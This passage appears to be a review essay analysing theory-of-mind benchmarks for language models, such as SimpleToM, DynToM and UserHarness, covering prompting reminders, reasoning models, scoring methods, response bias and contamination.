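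People seem to do so more reliably than models. Gu and colleagues gave crowdworkers 50 stories, five from each of the ten situations, and collected one answer to each of the 150 questions. The crowdworkers were accurate on all three kinds of question.

This comparison has several weaknesses. With 50 answers per kind of question, a human score of 90% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. Within a single situation, one careless answer changes the score by 20 points. Each question has only one answer, so the results can't show how often people disagree. Gu and colleagues also don't report whether the same person answered all three questions about a story. If different people did, the results can't show where an individual first goes wrong, and if the same person did, answering the mental-state question first may have acted as a reminder.

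The stories also favour people on the behaviour question, because crowdworkers checked the two predicted actions when the stories were filtered. This partly explains the high human scores. The filter didn't cover the judgement question, so the judgement scores are better evidence of a real difference between people and models. A sample of 50 is large enough to show a gap as large as the one between a high score and GPT-5's 40%, but too small to set a precise human standard.

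### What the character perceived

SimpleToM's mental-state question combines two inferences, first that Mary can't see into the can and then that she therefore doesn't know about the mould. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately, using stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM.

In one ToMi story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar where a cupboard holds some boots. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry. For the perception test, the model goes through the story sentence by sentence and lists who perceived each event. For the perception-to-belief test, it receives the correct list and has to predict where Lucas will look for the boots. The researchers also ask this question in the usual way, without the list. As with Sally's marble, the question is about behaviour, but answering it takes little more than knowing the character's belief.

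The table gives scores for the stories with a false belief.

| Model | Who perceived what (%) | Where Lucas will look, with the correct list (%) | Where Lucas will look, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 38.4 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Average of all eight models | 81.4 | 52.0 | 50.2 |

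Jung and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at working out what characters perceive but much worse at inferring from this what they believe. The averages support this, since supplying the correct list hardly helped. But results for individual models varied widely. Claude 3 Haiku gained 43 points from the list, while Llama-3 70B lost 48. The researchers presented the list in JSON, a data format that programs use. Correct information shouldn't make the problem harder, so some of the failures may come from trouble with the format.

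A high average perception score doesn't rule out perception as the cause of a particular wrong answer. The score is the share of sentences that a model labels correctly, and a story like this one has about twelve. A model that labels 95% of sentences correctly, with mistakes spread at random, would get every sentence right in only 54% of stories. Some mistakes are harmless, such as forgetting that Ella saw Lucas leave, but others lead to a wrong answer, such as listing Lucas as a witness when Ella moves the boots. Supplying the correct list does rule out perception as the cause, so that condition gives stronger evidence.

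Jung and colleagues then tried to find out what goes wrong between perception and belief. They used the correct lists to delete every sentence that Lucas hadn't perceived. Given only the remaining sentences, all five models they tested scored between 97% and 99% on the false-belief stories. The researchers infer that models have trouble ignoring information that the character lacks, and compare this with what psychologists call inhibitory control. The result fits that explanation, but the deletion also removes most of the difficulty. With the pantry gone from the story, the cupboard is the only place where the boots could be, so a model can answer "cupboard" without inferring what Lucas believes.

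The FANToM results suggest that difficulty ignoring information a character missed is only part of the problem. In one conversation, Gianna leaves to change her clothes, Sara and Javier talk about training their pets, and Gianna comes back. The models identified who heard each remark with 81% to 98% accuracy in the false-belief conversations. Jung and colleagues then required correct answers to five types of question about the same piece of information, including what Gianna believes about it and who else knows it. No model answered all five correctly more than 1.7% of the time, or more than 4.5% when given the correct list of who heard what. Deleting the remarks that the character had missed raised GPT-4o's score to 57%, but Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 6%.

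All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones. The method still works for any model, and SimpleToM would be better with an added question about whether Mary could see inside the can.

### Changing beliefs and hidden roles

In the stories described so far, a character's mental state hardly changes once the story has established it. DynToM, which Yang Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, follows characters through five scenes and tests models on how the characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions develop. It has 1,100 social settings and 78,100 questions, each with seven or eight options.

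Saxena and colleagues give an example set in a hotel. Henry, a business analyst, notices guests acting suspiciously in the lobby. Charles, a security guard, thinks it is a misunderstanding, and Henry believes that Charles is underestimating the danger. The guests turn out to be on a scavenger hunt. A member of staff then reports possible thefts, and Henry catches a colleague altering the inventory records. An "understanding" question asks what Henry believes in the first scene, and a "transformation" question asks how his belief changes over all five scenes.

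Saxena and colleagues treat understanding questions as explicit and transformation questions as applied, and tested three models on 3,000 questions.

| Model | Understanding (%) | Transformation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 16.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5 | 37.8 | −7.3 |

Guessing would score about 14%, and GPT-oss has a small gap because it scores close to that on both kinds of question. Qwen does better on the questions about change, which look harder. This is odd if a model has to identify each belief before it can describe how it changed. Qwen may be choosing a plausible course of events from the options without working out what Henry thinks in each scene. Llama's gap is closest to the expected pattern, but the questions about change are still about beliefs, not actions. DynToM's gap therefore measures the difficulty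 of combining several mental states, whereas SimpleToM's measures the difficulty of using one to predict or judge an action.

Hidden-role games offer a longer sequence of steps. In Avalon, each player secretly belongs to the good or the evil side. The version used in *AVCORP* (2026) has three good players and two evil ones, and the first side to win three quests wins the game. Good players share what they have noticed, while evil players invent and distort evidence to avoid detection. A model's win rate would be a poor way to diagnose its failures, because a player can reason well and still lose through bad luck or a teammate's mistakes.

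*AVCORP* breaks the reasoning into steps. In one example, an investigator infers from the first round's discussion that a certain player is probably evil, and rates the suspicion as strong. The investigator then infers that the player expects others to think an ambiguous situation will delay any accusation, and finally decides what to say. A model could go wrong at any of these steps. The game records which side each player is on, so the first inference is easy to check. It doesn't record what the player expected others to think, so *AVCORP* uses the investigator's own reasoning as the answer key. A mismatch at that step could mean that the model is wrong or that it has found another plausible reading of the player.

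### Does a model take these steps at all?

The order of steps in first-failure scoring comes from an account of how someone could reason about Mary, which Gu and colleagues draw as a chain from percepts to mental states, then to behaviour and then to judgement. But they put each question to a model separately, so it may answer the behaviour question without first inferring what Mary knows, or judge her without first predicting her behaviour.

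Llama-3.1-8B departed far from the order. In Gu and colleagues' results, it scored 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. It got the behaviour question wrong and the judgement question right in 33% of stories, and did the reverse in 17%. If the two answers were independent, we would expect almost the same figures, 34% (0.615 × 0.546) and 17% (0.385 × 0.454). There is no sign that the model's judgements depended on its predictions, so it would be wrong to describe it as failing at behaviour, before judgement.

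Qwen-2.5-7B doesn't follow the order either. In Saxena and colleagues' study, it scored 23 percentage points higher on judging actions than on predicting behaviour, so in at least 23% of stories it judged the action correctly after predicting the wrong one.

Even a model that reasons carefully may not follow this order, since it can judge Mary's purchase without first predicting it. Predicting behaviour and judging it would then each depend directly on the inferred mental state, and researchers should score each over all the stories in which the model got the mental state right. For the imaginary model, this gives 5 out of 9 for behaviour and 3 out of 9 for judgement, including the correct judgement in story 8 that first-failure scoring ignores.

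A first failure does show that the model's answers are inconsistent. If a model answers that Mary is unaware of the mould and also that she will report it, the two answers conflict, whatever process produced them. This conclusion still assumes that the first answer reflects some understanding. A model that answers "no" by habit would pass every mental-state question in SimpleToM, so the scoring would record its failure one step too late.

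The inconsistency has more than one possible cause. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. The first is to decide whether the situation calls for thinking about someone's mind at all, and how many layers of "she thinks that he thinks" it needs. The second is to make the right inference. They argue that most tests of language models skip the first step. SimpleToM's mental-state question does too, because it specifies whose knowledge to consider and which fact matters. The behaviour question leaves both decisions to the model. A model that fails the behaviour question may have worked out what Mary knows but then lost track of it or drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or it may never have considered her knowledge.

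## What reminders, reasoning and examples reveal about the failure

GPT-4o nearly always recognises that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet it predicts her behaviour no better than chance and usually calls her purchase unreasonable. It may be unable to infer what follows from Mary's unawareness, which Saxena and colleagues call "capacity limitation". Or it may have the ability but use it only when something in the prompt leads it to, which they call "latent competence". They point out that the two explanations call for different remedies. Developers would have to build a missing ability, but they may only need a better way to draw out an unused one.

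Supplying one step of the reasoning can help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that Mary will report the mould, and a researcher asks again, adding to the prompt that Mary doesn't know about it. If the model still predicts a report, it has trouble inferring her action from her ignorance. If it now predicts that she will pay, it can make that inference, and its original mistake probably came at an earlier step.

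### From a general hint to a reminder

Gu and colleagues gave three models several kinds of help, from vague to specific:

- a general instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) to consider everyone's mental state
- a request to "think step by step" and write out the reasoning before answering
- an awareness instruction, to "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of"
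- a mental-state reminder, which puts the mental-state question and the model's own earlier answer to it into the prompt.

They tried the awareness instruction in the system prompt, where the model still answered straight away, and with step-by-step reasoning. They also combined it with the reminder. The table gives each model's behaviour score followed by its judgement score.

| Help | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-405B (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
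|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| General instruction | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| Step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Awareness instruction, immediate answer | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Awareness instruction, step by step | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder, immediate answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
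| Reminder and awareness instruction, step by step | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The general instruction made little difference, and neither did giving GPT-4o and Claude a persona, such as a clinical psychologist or a philosophy lecturer. The largest gain in judgement came from telling Claude it was a partner at a law firm, which raised its score from 24.9% to 32.0%.

The reminder did much more for behaviour than for judgement. A model that always acted on its own reminder would score about as well on the applied questions as on the mental-state question, so we can work out how much of the gap the reminder closes:

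share closed = (score with help − score without help) / (mental-state score − score without help).

The reminder closes 72% of the gap in GPT-4o's behaviour score ((82.8 − 49.5) / (95.6 − 49.5) = 72%), but only 33% of the gap in its judgement score. The difference between the two is larger for Llama-3.1-405B, at 79% and 18%, and smaller for Claude, at 97% and 81%.

The behaviour results favour the unused-ability explanation, because all three models usually predict the right action once the prompt states that the character is unaware. The judgement results are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o still called actions like Mary's unreasonable 58% of the time, even when its own statement that she doesn't know about the mould appeared directly above the question.

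When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, the awareness instruction raised its judgement score by only 5 points. Step-by-step reasoning without the instruction raised it by 24 points, and the two together raised it by 71. So GPT-4o can reach the right judgement, but only if it writes out its reasoning and the prompt directs that reasoning towards what people know. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the instruction was in the system prompt in one case and after the question in the other.

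The two explanations can therefore both be partly true of one model. GPT-4o seems unable to judge these actions reliably in a single step but able to do so in several. The reminder alone brought Claude to 84.1% on judgement, more than step-by-step reasoning with the awareness instruction did. For GPT-4o, the reminder was much less effective than that combination.

Reminders can also help very little or do harm. GPT-3.5 got most mental-state questions wrong, so its reminders usually stated that the character was aware, and its behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's judgement score fell from 54.6% to 27.2%, although most of its reminders were correct. One possible reason is that the mental-state question quotes the hidden fact in full, so the reminder mentions the mould a second time. This may draw a weak model's attention to the mould more than to Mary's ignorance of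 it.

### The snake in the toolbox

GPT-4o's written reasoning about Emily's toolbox suggests why "think step by step" is not enough. The model first wrote that the toolbox contained a venomous snake, then that the neighbour saw Emily carrying it. It concluded from this that "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety". It added that a neighbour who knew about or suspected the snake would put safety first, and chose the option of keeping a distance and alerting animal control.

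Each step is sensible if the neighbour knows about the snake. GPT-4o never checks in its reasoning whether they do, although it answers that question correctly when asked. When the awareness instruction was added, it wrote that the neighbour did not know about the snake and predicted that they would offer to help.

Claude's reasoning about William's spider bite and the volleyball tournament went wrong at a different point. Given the awareness instruction, Claude asked what William's colleague knew, but left the question open because the answer wasn't in the story, and criticised the colleague either way. When Gu and colleagues added the reminder, Claude started from its earlier answer that the colleague was probably unaware, and judged the colleague's behaviour reasonable.

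GPT-4o's reasoning left out what the neighbour knew, while Claude's covered what the colleague knew but didn't reach the obvious conclusion. An instruction to consider awareness was enough to correct the omission in the toolbox story, but in the volleyball story the model also had to be given the conclusion.

These are two selected examples, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. But adding an instruction to cover what the characters knew raised GPT-4o's judgement score from 39.2% to 86.7%, which also suggests that its step-by-step reasoning didn't regularly cover this without the instruction.

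### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before every answer without being prompted to. If models failed SimpleToM only because they think too little, reasoning models should do well on it.

| Reasoning model | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 44.8 | 27.0 |
| o1 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 60.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
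| o3-mini | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Reasoning models do somewhat better on judgement than other large models, the best of which, GPT-4.5-preview, scored 26.7%. But only DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored above chance on both applied questions. Setting o1 to high effort added 1.4 points for behaviour and 0.8 for judgement, both well within the margin of error.

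The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. On the behaviour question, o1-preview produced an average of 536 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. GPT-4o with the awareness instruction averaged 230 and scored higher on both behaviour and judgement. Gu and colleagues suggest that o1-preview's long reasoning may include reviewing its own steps, which would have a similar effect to a person prompting it. They can't confirm this because OpenAI hides the reasoning of its o1 models. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why the later o1 did so much worse.

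Research on other tests supports the view that extra reasoning does not fix the failure. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower on theory-of-mind tasks when pushed to reason harder, and higher when the length of their reasoning was limited. Ordinary models, however, improved when asked to reason step by step. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes "thought-tracing", a method that tracks several hypotheses about what a character thinks. It produces shorter reasoning than o1 or DeepSeek-R1 but scores better, so the survey concludes that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the amount.

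Reasoning effort may not matter on simple explicit questions. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to believe that an object was in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability of almost 100% at low, medium and high effort. GPT-5 also calls most SimpleToM characters unreasonable, but this result suggests that its trouble with the judgement question is unlikely to come from difficulty representing false beliefs.

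There is little evidence about models released in 2026. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested some of them on a collection that includes SimpleToM. On 946 questions that require applying a mental state, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 62.7% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 70.7%. On the 200 such questions from BigToM, they scored 92.0% and 87.5%. If the overall figures include those 200 questions and weight every question equally, the models got about 55% and 66% of the others right. This would fit a continuing gap, since BigToM's stories state what characters notice. But GPT-3.5 scored 65.6% on the same 946 questions after getting almost every behaviour question wrong in Gu and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

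Newer models have clearly improved at stating beliefs consistently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro score above 60 on a measure that gives credit only if a model answers every linked question about a scenario correctly. The best score in 2023 was 12.3, and people score 87.5. It remains to be tested whether these models also use such beliefs unprompted when predicting and judging actions.

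### Answered examples and brief retraining

A reminder gives a model information about the story it is being asked about. Saxena and colleagues compared reminders with showing the model how to answer a similar question. They gave three open models one SimpleToM behaviour question with its correct answer, then asked them another from the same family of scenarios.

In one condition, the researchers put this example in the prompt. In the other, they used it to train a small set of adjustable weights attached to the top quarter of the model's layers, leaving the original weights unchanged. They trained the added weights for three steps, asked the new question, and then reset them.

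The training reduces a loss that depends on how the model rates the possible answers:

*L* = −log( exp(*s*_correct) / Σ exp(*s*_k) ).

Here, *s*_k is the model's log-probability for answer *k*, and the sum runs over all the answer options. If the model gives "report the mouldy crisps" four times the probability of "pay", the correct answer, the fraction is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If it gives them equal probability, the loss is 0.69. Training shifts the model towards the correct answer in the example, in the hope that the shift will carry over to the next story.

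Again, the table gives the behaviour score followed by the judgement score.

| Help | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) | GPT-oss-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Answered example in the prompt | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Brief retraining | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
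| Reminder and brief retraining | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

The reminder alone raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour by 34 points, and retraining on top of it added another 6.5. Retraining on the text of the example without its answer hardly changed the models' overall scores, so any benefit came from seeing the right answer.

The answered example raised Llama's behaviour score by 37 points but cut its judgement score almost in half, to 14.0%. Qwen's judgement score fell by 29 points. If the example had led these models to think about what characters know, their judgements should have improved too. They probably learned a narrower rule, such as "choose the ordinary action", which would raise their behaviour scores but would not help them judge whether an action was reasonable.

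GPT-oss responded differently. The example raised its judgement score from 3.1% to 26.8%, and an example from an unrelated family of scenarios raised it to 42.2%, but both scores are below chance. The unrelated example left its behaviour score unchanged at 73.4%. GPT-oss answered every mental-state question correctly, so every reminder it received was accurate, yet it still condemned 82% of the characters when given the reminder.

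In other tests, the examples helped partly by revealing facts. Hi-ToM asks about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. Up to four answered questions about the same story raised Llama's score from 41.4% to 60.3%, but answered questions about other stories raised it only to 42.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on information about that story, so it is not good evidence that the examples drew out a hidden ability to reason about nested beliefs.

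The clearest sign of a missing ability comes from DynToM's five-scene stories. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene, so the models only had to describe how these changed. Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%. But examples with answers raised Llama's score to 32.6%, so part of the difficulty may be in using such a table. In a similar case, Llama-3 70B did worse when given a correct list of who had perceived what.

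### Keeping track outside the model

Another approach is to take some of the work away from the model. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, describe an external procedure that goes through a story event by event and keeps separate records of the world and of each person's mind. After each event, it:

1. records the new state of the world, *E*
2. works out which part of it each person could observe, *O*
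3. updates each person's belief, *B*, from their previous belief and what they observed
4. derives each person's action from their belief and their goal.

The third step, *B*_t = Γ(*B*_{t−1}, *O*_t), contains the crucial rule. The state of the world doesn't appear in the formula, so a fact can enter a person's belief only if that person observed it or heard about it. When Anne moves Sally's marble, the record of the world changes to "box", but Sally's record remains "basket" because she was out of the room. The language model translates the story into these records and checks the result, and the procedure selects the answer that fits them.

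Qian and colleagues tested the procedure on five sets of questions, including ToMi, BigToM and Hi-ToM but not SimpleToM. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when it answered directly and 95.6% with the procedure. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.7% to 92.3%. Claude Opus had the best result, 95.94%.

To test whether instructions alone would work as well as the full procedure, the researchers explained the same categories and rules in the prompt and asked the model to keep the records in its own reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached 77.7% this way, only 5 points more than without the instructions. Its score rose from 86.9% to 98.3% on BigToM but fell on MuMA-ToM, where characters can help or mislead one another through what they say. The full procedure's advantage therefore comes mainly from enforcing the rules rather than from explaining them in the prompt.

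The procedure shows that separating what is true from what each person has observed removes most of the difficulty in these tests. It is weak evidence about the model's own theory of mind, because the outside program does much of the separating. Qian and colleagues also ran a version that used rules and no language model. It averaged 75.6%, higher than GPT-5.4 answering directly, and got every ToMi question right. They had refined its rules using the test questions, but not the answers. Because this version did so well, they warn that some existing tests may overestimate models' theory of mind.

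The rules alone scored 6.75% on BigToM, where the stories are more varied. SimpleToM would probably be even harder, because rules about who entered or left a room can't establish that a shopper can't see into a can of Pringles. A language model could supply that inference, as it already does on the mental-state question. The procedure would then force the predictions to agree with that inference, though no one appears to have tried this.

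### What a recovered score proves

The reminder states that Mary is unaware, but it also signals that her awareness matters to the next question. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this second effect. A higher score with the reminder could therefore mean that, without it, the model had failed either to infer what Mary knew or to identify her knowledge as relevant.

The awareness instruction separates these to some extent, because it indicates what matters without giving the answer. Even with an immediate answer, it raised GPT-4o's behaviour score by 19 points, compared with 33 for the reminder. The figures were 25 and 31 for Llama-3.1-405B, and 22 and 30 for Claude. So each model made more than half of the improvement without being told what any character knew. This suggests that the models' main difficulty in predicting behaviour is recognising when to consider someone's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues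 reached a similar conclusion from T4D, where telling models that an object's location mattered helped them.

A hint may also change the meaning of the judgement question. "Reasonable" could mean reasonable given the facts or reasonable given Mary's evidence, and an instruction to think about what she is aware of makes the second reading more natural. Some of GPT-4o's rise from 39.2% to 86.7% may therefore come from a clearer question rather than better use of theory of mind. This objection doesn't apply to the behaviour question, since "What will Mary likely do next?" has no comparable second meaning.

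Saxena and colleagues caution that recovery shows a model can do better than its ordinary score, but not that it already had all the knowledge it needed, because the help may have supplied some. Errors that persist despite help do not prove that an ability is missing either, since a different kind of help might work. Elsewhere they describe applied theory of mind as often latent in models rather than absent, which goes further than this reasoning allows. That description is fair for the behaviour results of the larger models that Gu and colleagues tested, but not for GPT-oss's judgements.

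An ability that a model has but doesn't use is of limited practical value. Gu and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that has read complaints about a growth hormone in the food at Bob's Burgers, where an athlete named Matt regularly eats. If the assistant assumes that Matt knows this too, it will expect him to refuse the burger and see no need to warn him. A reminder that Matt doesn't know would solve the problem, but somebody would first have to notice that the assistant needed one.

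A standing instruction to consider what people know would be easier to provide. SimpleToM can't show how well it would work, because all of its characters are uninformed. An instruction that only made models treat every character as uninformed would raise their scores just as much.

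## Ruling out response bias, shortcuts and scoring effects

Response bias could also raise or lower a model's SimpleToM scores, because the correct answer is always "no" to the mental-state question and "reasonable" to the judgement question. A program that always gave those two answers would score 100% on both questions without reading a story. If it answered "no" and "not reasonable" instead, it would score 100% on mental state and 0% on judgement, which would look like an extreme explicit-to-applied gap.

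When Saxena and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20B, it scored 100.0% on mental states and 3.1% on judgement. "No" and "not reasonable" are both negative answers, so a general preference for negative answers would produce a similar pattern. Quesque and Rossetti require a valid test to rule out lower-level explanations for success, and the same requirement should therefore apply to failures.

### When the right answer never changes

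Llama-3.2-1B's results are the clearest sign of possible response bias. In Gu and colleagues' study, it scored 91.8% on mental states but only 22.1% on behaviour and 49.3% on judgement. It may be answering "no" to most questions.

A balanced test would show whether it does. Let *n*_u be the share of unaware characters about whom a model answers "no", and *n*_a the share of aware characters about whom it answers "no". Its balanced accuracy is

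(*n*_u + 1 − *n*_a) / 2.

SimpleToM measures only *n*_u, so Llama-3.2-1B's published score of 91.8% doesn't show whether the model can tell aware characters from unaware ones. If it answers "no" 91.8% of the time whatever the story, *n*_a is also 91.8% and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If it wrongly answers "no" for only 10% of aware characters, its balanced accuracy is 90.9%.

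There is some evidence that a preference for negative answers doesn't explain the judgement scores of Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They did just as badly when asked whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, where the right answer is negative. They may still have a habit of finding fault with people. This check didn't cover the small models, which are more likely to prefer negative answers.

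### A matched pair of stories

Gu and colleagues left out well-informed characters because a model that assumes everyone knows what the reader knows would be right about all of them. That is a good reason not to score such stories on their own, but not a reason to leave them out, because without them a model that assumes nobody knows anything will get every question right.

Each kind of story exposes the habit that the other rewards, so a test needs both. A matched pair could look like this:

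- **Unaware:** There are mouldy crisps in a can of Pringles. Mary takes the can from the supermarket shelf and walks to the till.
- **Aware:** There are mouldy crisps in a can of Pringles. Mary opens the can by the supermarket shelf, looks inside and walks to the till.

Neither story states what Mary knows, and both stop where she could either pay or complain. The second story reverses the correct answers to all three questions: she is aware of the mould, she will probably report it, and paying would be unreasonable.

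| How the model answers | Unaware story | Aware story | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if Mary knows what the reader knows | Wrong | Right | No |
| As if nobody knows the hidden fact | Right | Wrong | No |
| By guessing | Right half the time | Right half the time | A quarter of the time |
| From what Mary could find out | Right | Right | Yes |

BigToM already scores its stories in matched pairs, but a model could still use a shortcut by learning that "looks inside" means "aware". A third story would detect this shortcut. In it, Mary opens a tin of biscuits, looks inside, and then takes the unopened Pringles to the till. Like Ullman's transparent bag, this story changes what the character can know while keeping most of the words.

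Including characters who know about the problem would also help to interpret the effects of prompting. GPT-4o judged far more characters correctly when told to reason about what each person is aware of. If, given the same instruction, it also excused Mary when she had seen the mould and paid anyway, the instruction would have made it more lenient rather than better at using what she knows.

### Two studies, two sets of scores

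Both Gu and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on all of SimpleToM's stories but got very different results. The last column gives the explicit-to-applied gap.

| Model | Study | Mental state (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) | Overall (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 72 |
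| Qwen-2.5-7B | Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 41.7 | 52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 21 |

Llama does better overall in the first study and Qwen in the second. The model with the larger gap also changes. Chance can't explain this, since the margins of error are at most about three points. Qwen's judgement score differs by 50.6 points between the studies, so it must have answered at least half of the stories differently.

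The studies differ most obviously in how they obtained answers. Gu and colleagues told the model to reply with just "(A)" or "(B)" and used the least random setting available, except for reasoning models. Saxena and colleagues also listed the options, but compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each one as a continuation of the prompt.

The second method adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

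log P(option) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Every extra token can only lower this sum, so the method tends to favour short options. Saxena and colleagues don't mention correcting for length. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a four-token option gets 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and an eight-token option gets 0.8⁸, or 0.17. The real effect may be much smaller, because when the prompt has already listed an option, its later words are easy to predict.

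A model may also find some words more probable whatever the story. Suppose it gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2 when it sees the question without the story, and 0.6 and 0.3 when it sees both. Its answer counts as "No", although the story made "Yes" more likely. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the option's score without the story:

corrected score = log P(option | story, question) − log P(option | question).

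In this example, the corrected score is −0.15 for "No" and 0.41 for "Yes", so the answer changes.

When a test scores probabilities, a model can't lose marks by replying in the wrong format or gain them by repeating a letter. Repetition is a concern for the mental-state reminder because in Gu and colleagues' printed example, the correct answer is "(A)" both in the reminder and in the question that follows. A model could get that question right by copying its previous letter. But the reminder also helped in Saxena and colleagues' study, where the model didn't have to produce a letter, so letter-copying is unlikely to be the main reason reminders work.

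The method puts GPT-oss-20B at a greater disadvantage because this model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Saxena and colleagues scored the options immediately after the prompt. Their "step by step" condition on SimpleToM added an instruction to think, but they still scored the options without letting the model write anything first. With that instruction, GPT-oss-20B's judgement score rose from 3.1% to 8.0%. It might score higher if it could write out its reasoning before answering.

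Differences in the prompts may also matter, as may the Llama version, since Gu and colleagues used one labelled "Turbo". Both papers list the same version of Qwen, so the version can't explain Qwen's results. Saxena and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so the scoring method remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Researchers could test this by applying both scoring methods to one model with identical prompts, and by repeating each question with the options swapped.

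Both models have a positive gap in both studies, but the size of the gap, and which model has the larger one, depend on how the researchers ran the test. Comparisons within a study, such as scores with and without a reminder, are safer because the procedure stays the same.

### Models that wrote the test or may have seen it

Gu and colleagues tested several models, including the four that wrote the stories. A model might find its own stories easier because they follow the patterns it learned about what is normal. The overall scores don't show a large advantage. The four writers average 61% on behaviour prediction, while two models that wrote none of the stories, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4.5-preview, score 58.2% and 67.8%. This is weak evidence, since the models also differ in ability. A better test would compare each writer's scores on its own stories with its scores on the other writers' stories.

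The writing process also gives evidence about the cause of the gap. GPT-4o wrote many suitable actions when it was told that the main character was unaware and asked for a likely next action. When it had to choose between two such actions without that information, it did no better than chance. This fits the evidence from reminders that it can predict the right action once the prompt includes the fact that the character is unaware.

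Contamination is a separate problem, because Gu and colleagues put the stories and answers online, where developers may collect them as training data. A model could benefit without memorising all 1,147 stories, because it could answer two-thirds of the questions with two simple rules ("not aware" and "reasonable").

Contamination can't account for the scores of models released before the test first appeared in October 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which has the highest behaviour score. It could have affected later models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, but GPT-5's 40.0% on judgement doesn't suggest that it had learned the answers. Contamination is a bigger concern for future high scores. Hu and colleagues warn that developers of closed models may keep adding new test items to the training data, so that scores improve while the underlying computation stays the same,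 which they call "training away". New stories would help to detect this, especially if some characters were aware of the hidden fact, because a model that had learned to call everyone reasonable would get those stories wrong.

### Safety training and cue words

Safety training could lead a model to answer the behaviour question with the advice it would give. A chatbot should tell someone who asks about mouldy crisps to report them, and it may give the same answer when asked what Mary will do. GPT-4o's reasoning about Emily's toolbox reads somewhat like a recommendation, since it calls alerting animal control a "more logical and safer response".

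This explanation is plausible but untested. The models' good predictions in the healthcare stories are evidence against it, because cautious advice would often be the wrong answer there.

Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each story's situation from 1 to 5 for how harmful and how unethical it is, and released the ratings. If safety training causes the wrong predictions, models should make more of them in more harmful stories. But dramatic facts may be harder to ignore for other reasons. Stories with a pleasant surprise would separate the two explanations better. Suppose a second-hand coat has £500 sewn into its lining, and a shopper who tries it on finds it much too small. If a model predicts that the shopper will buy it anyway, it has made the usual mistake even though the story contains no danger to warn anyone about.

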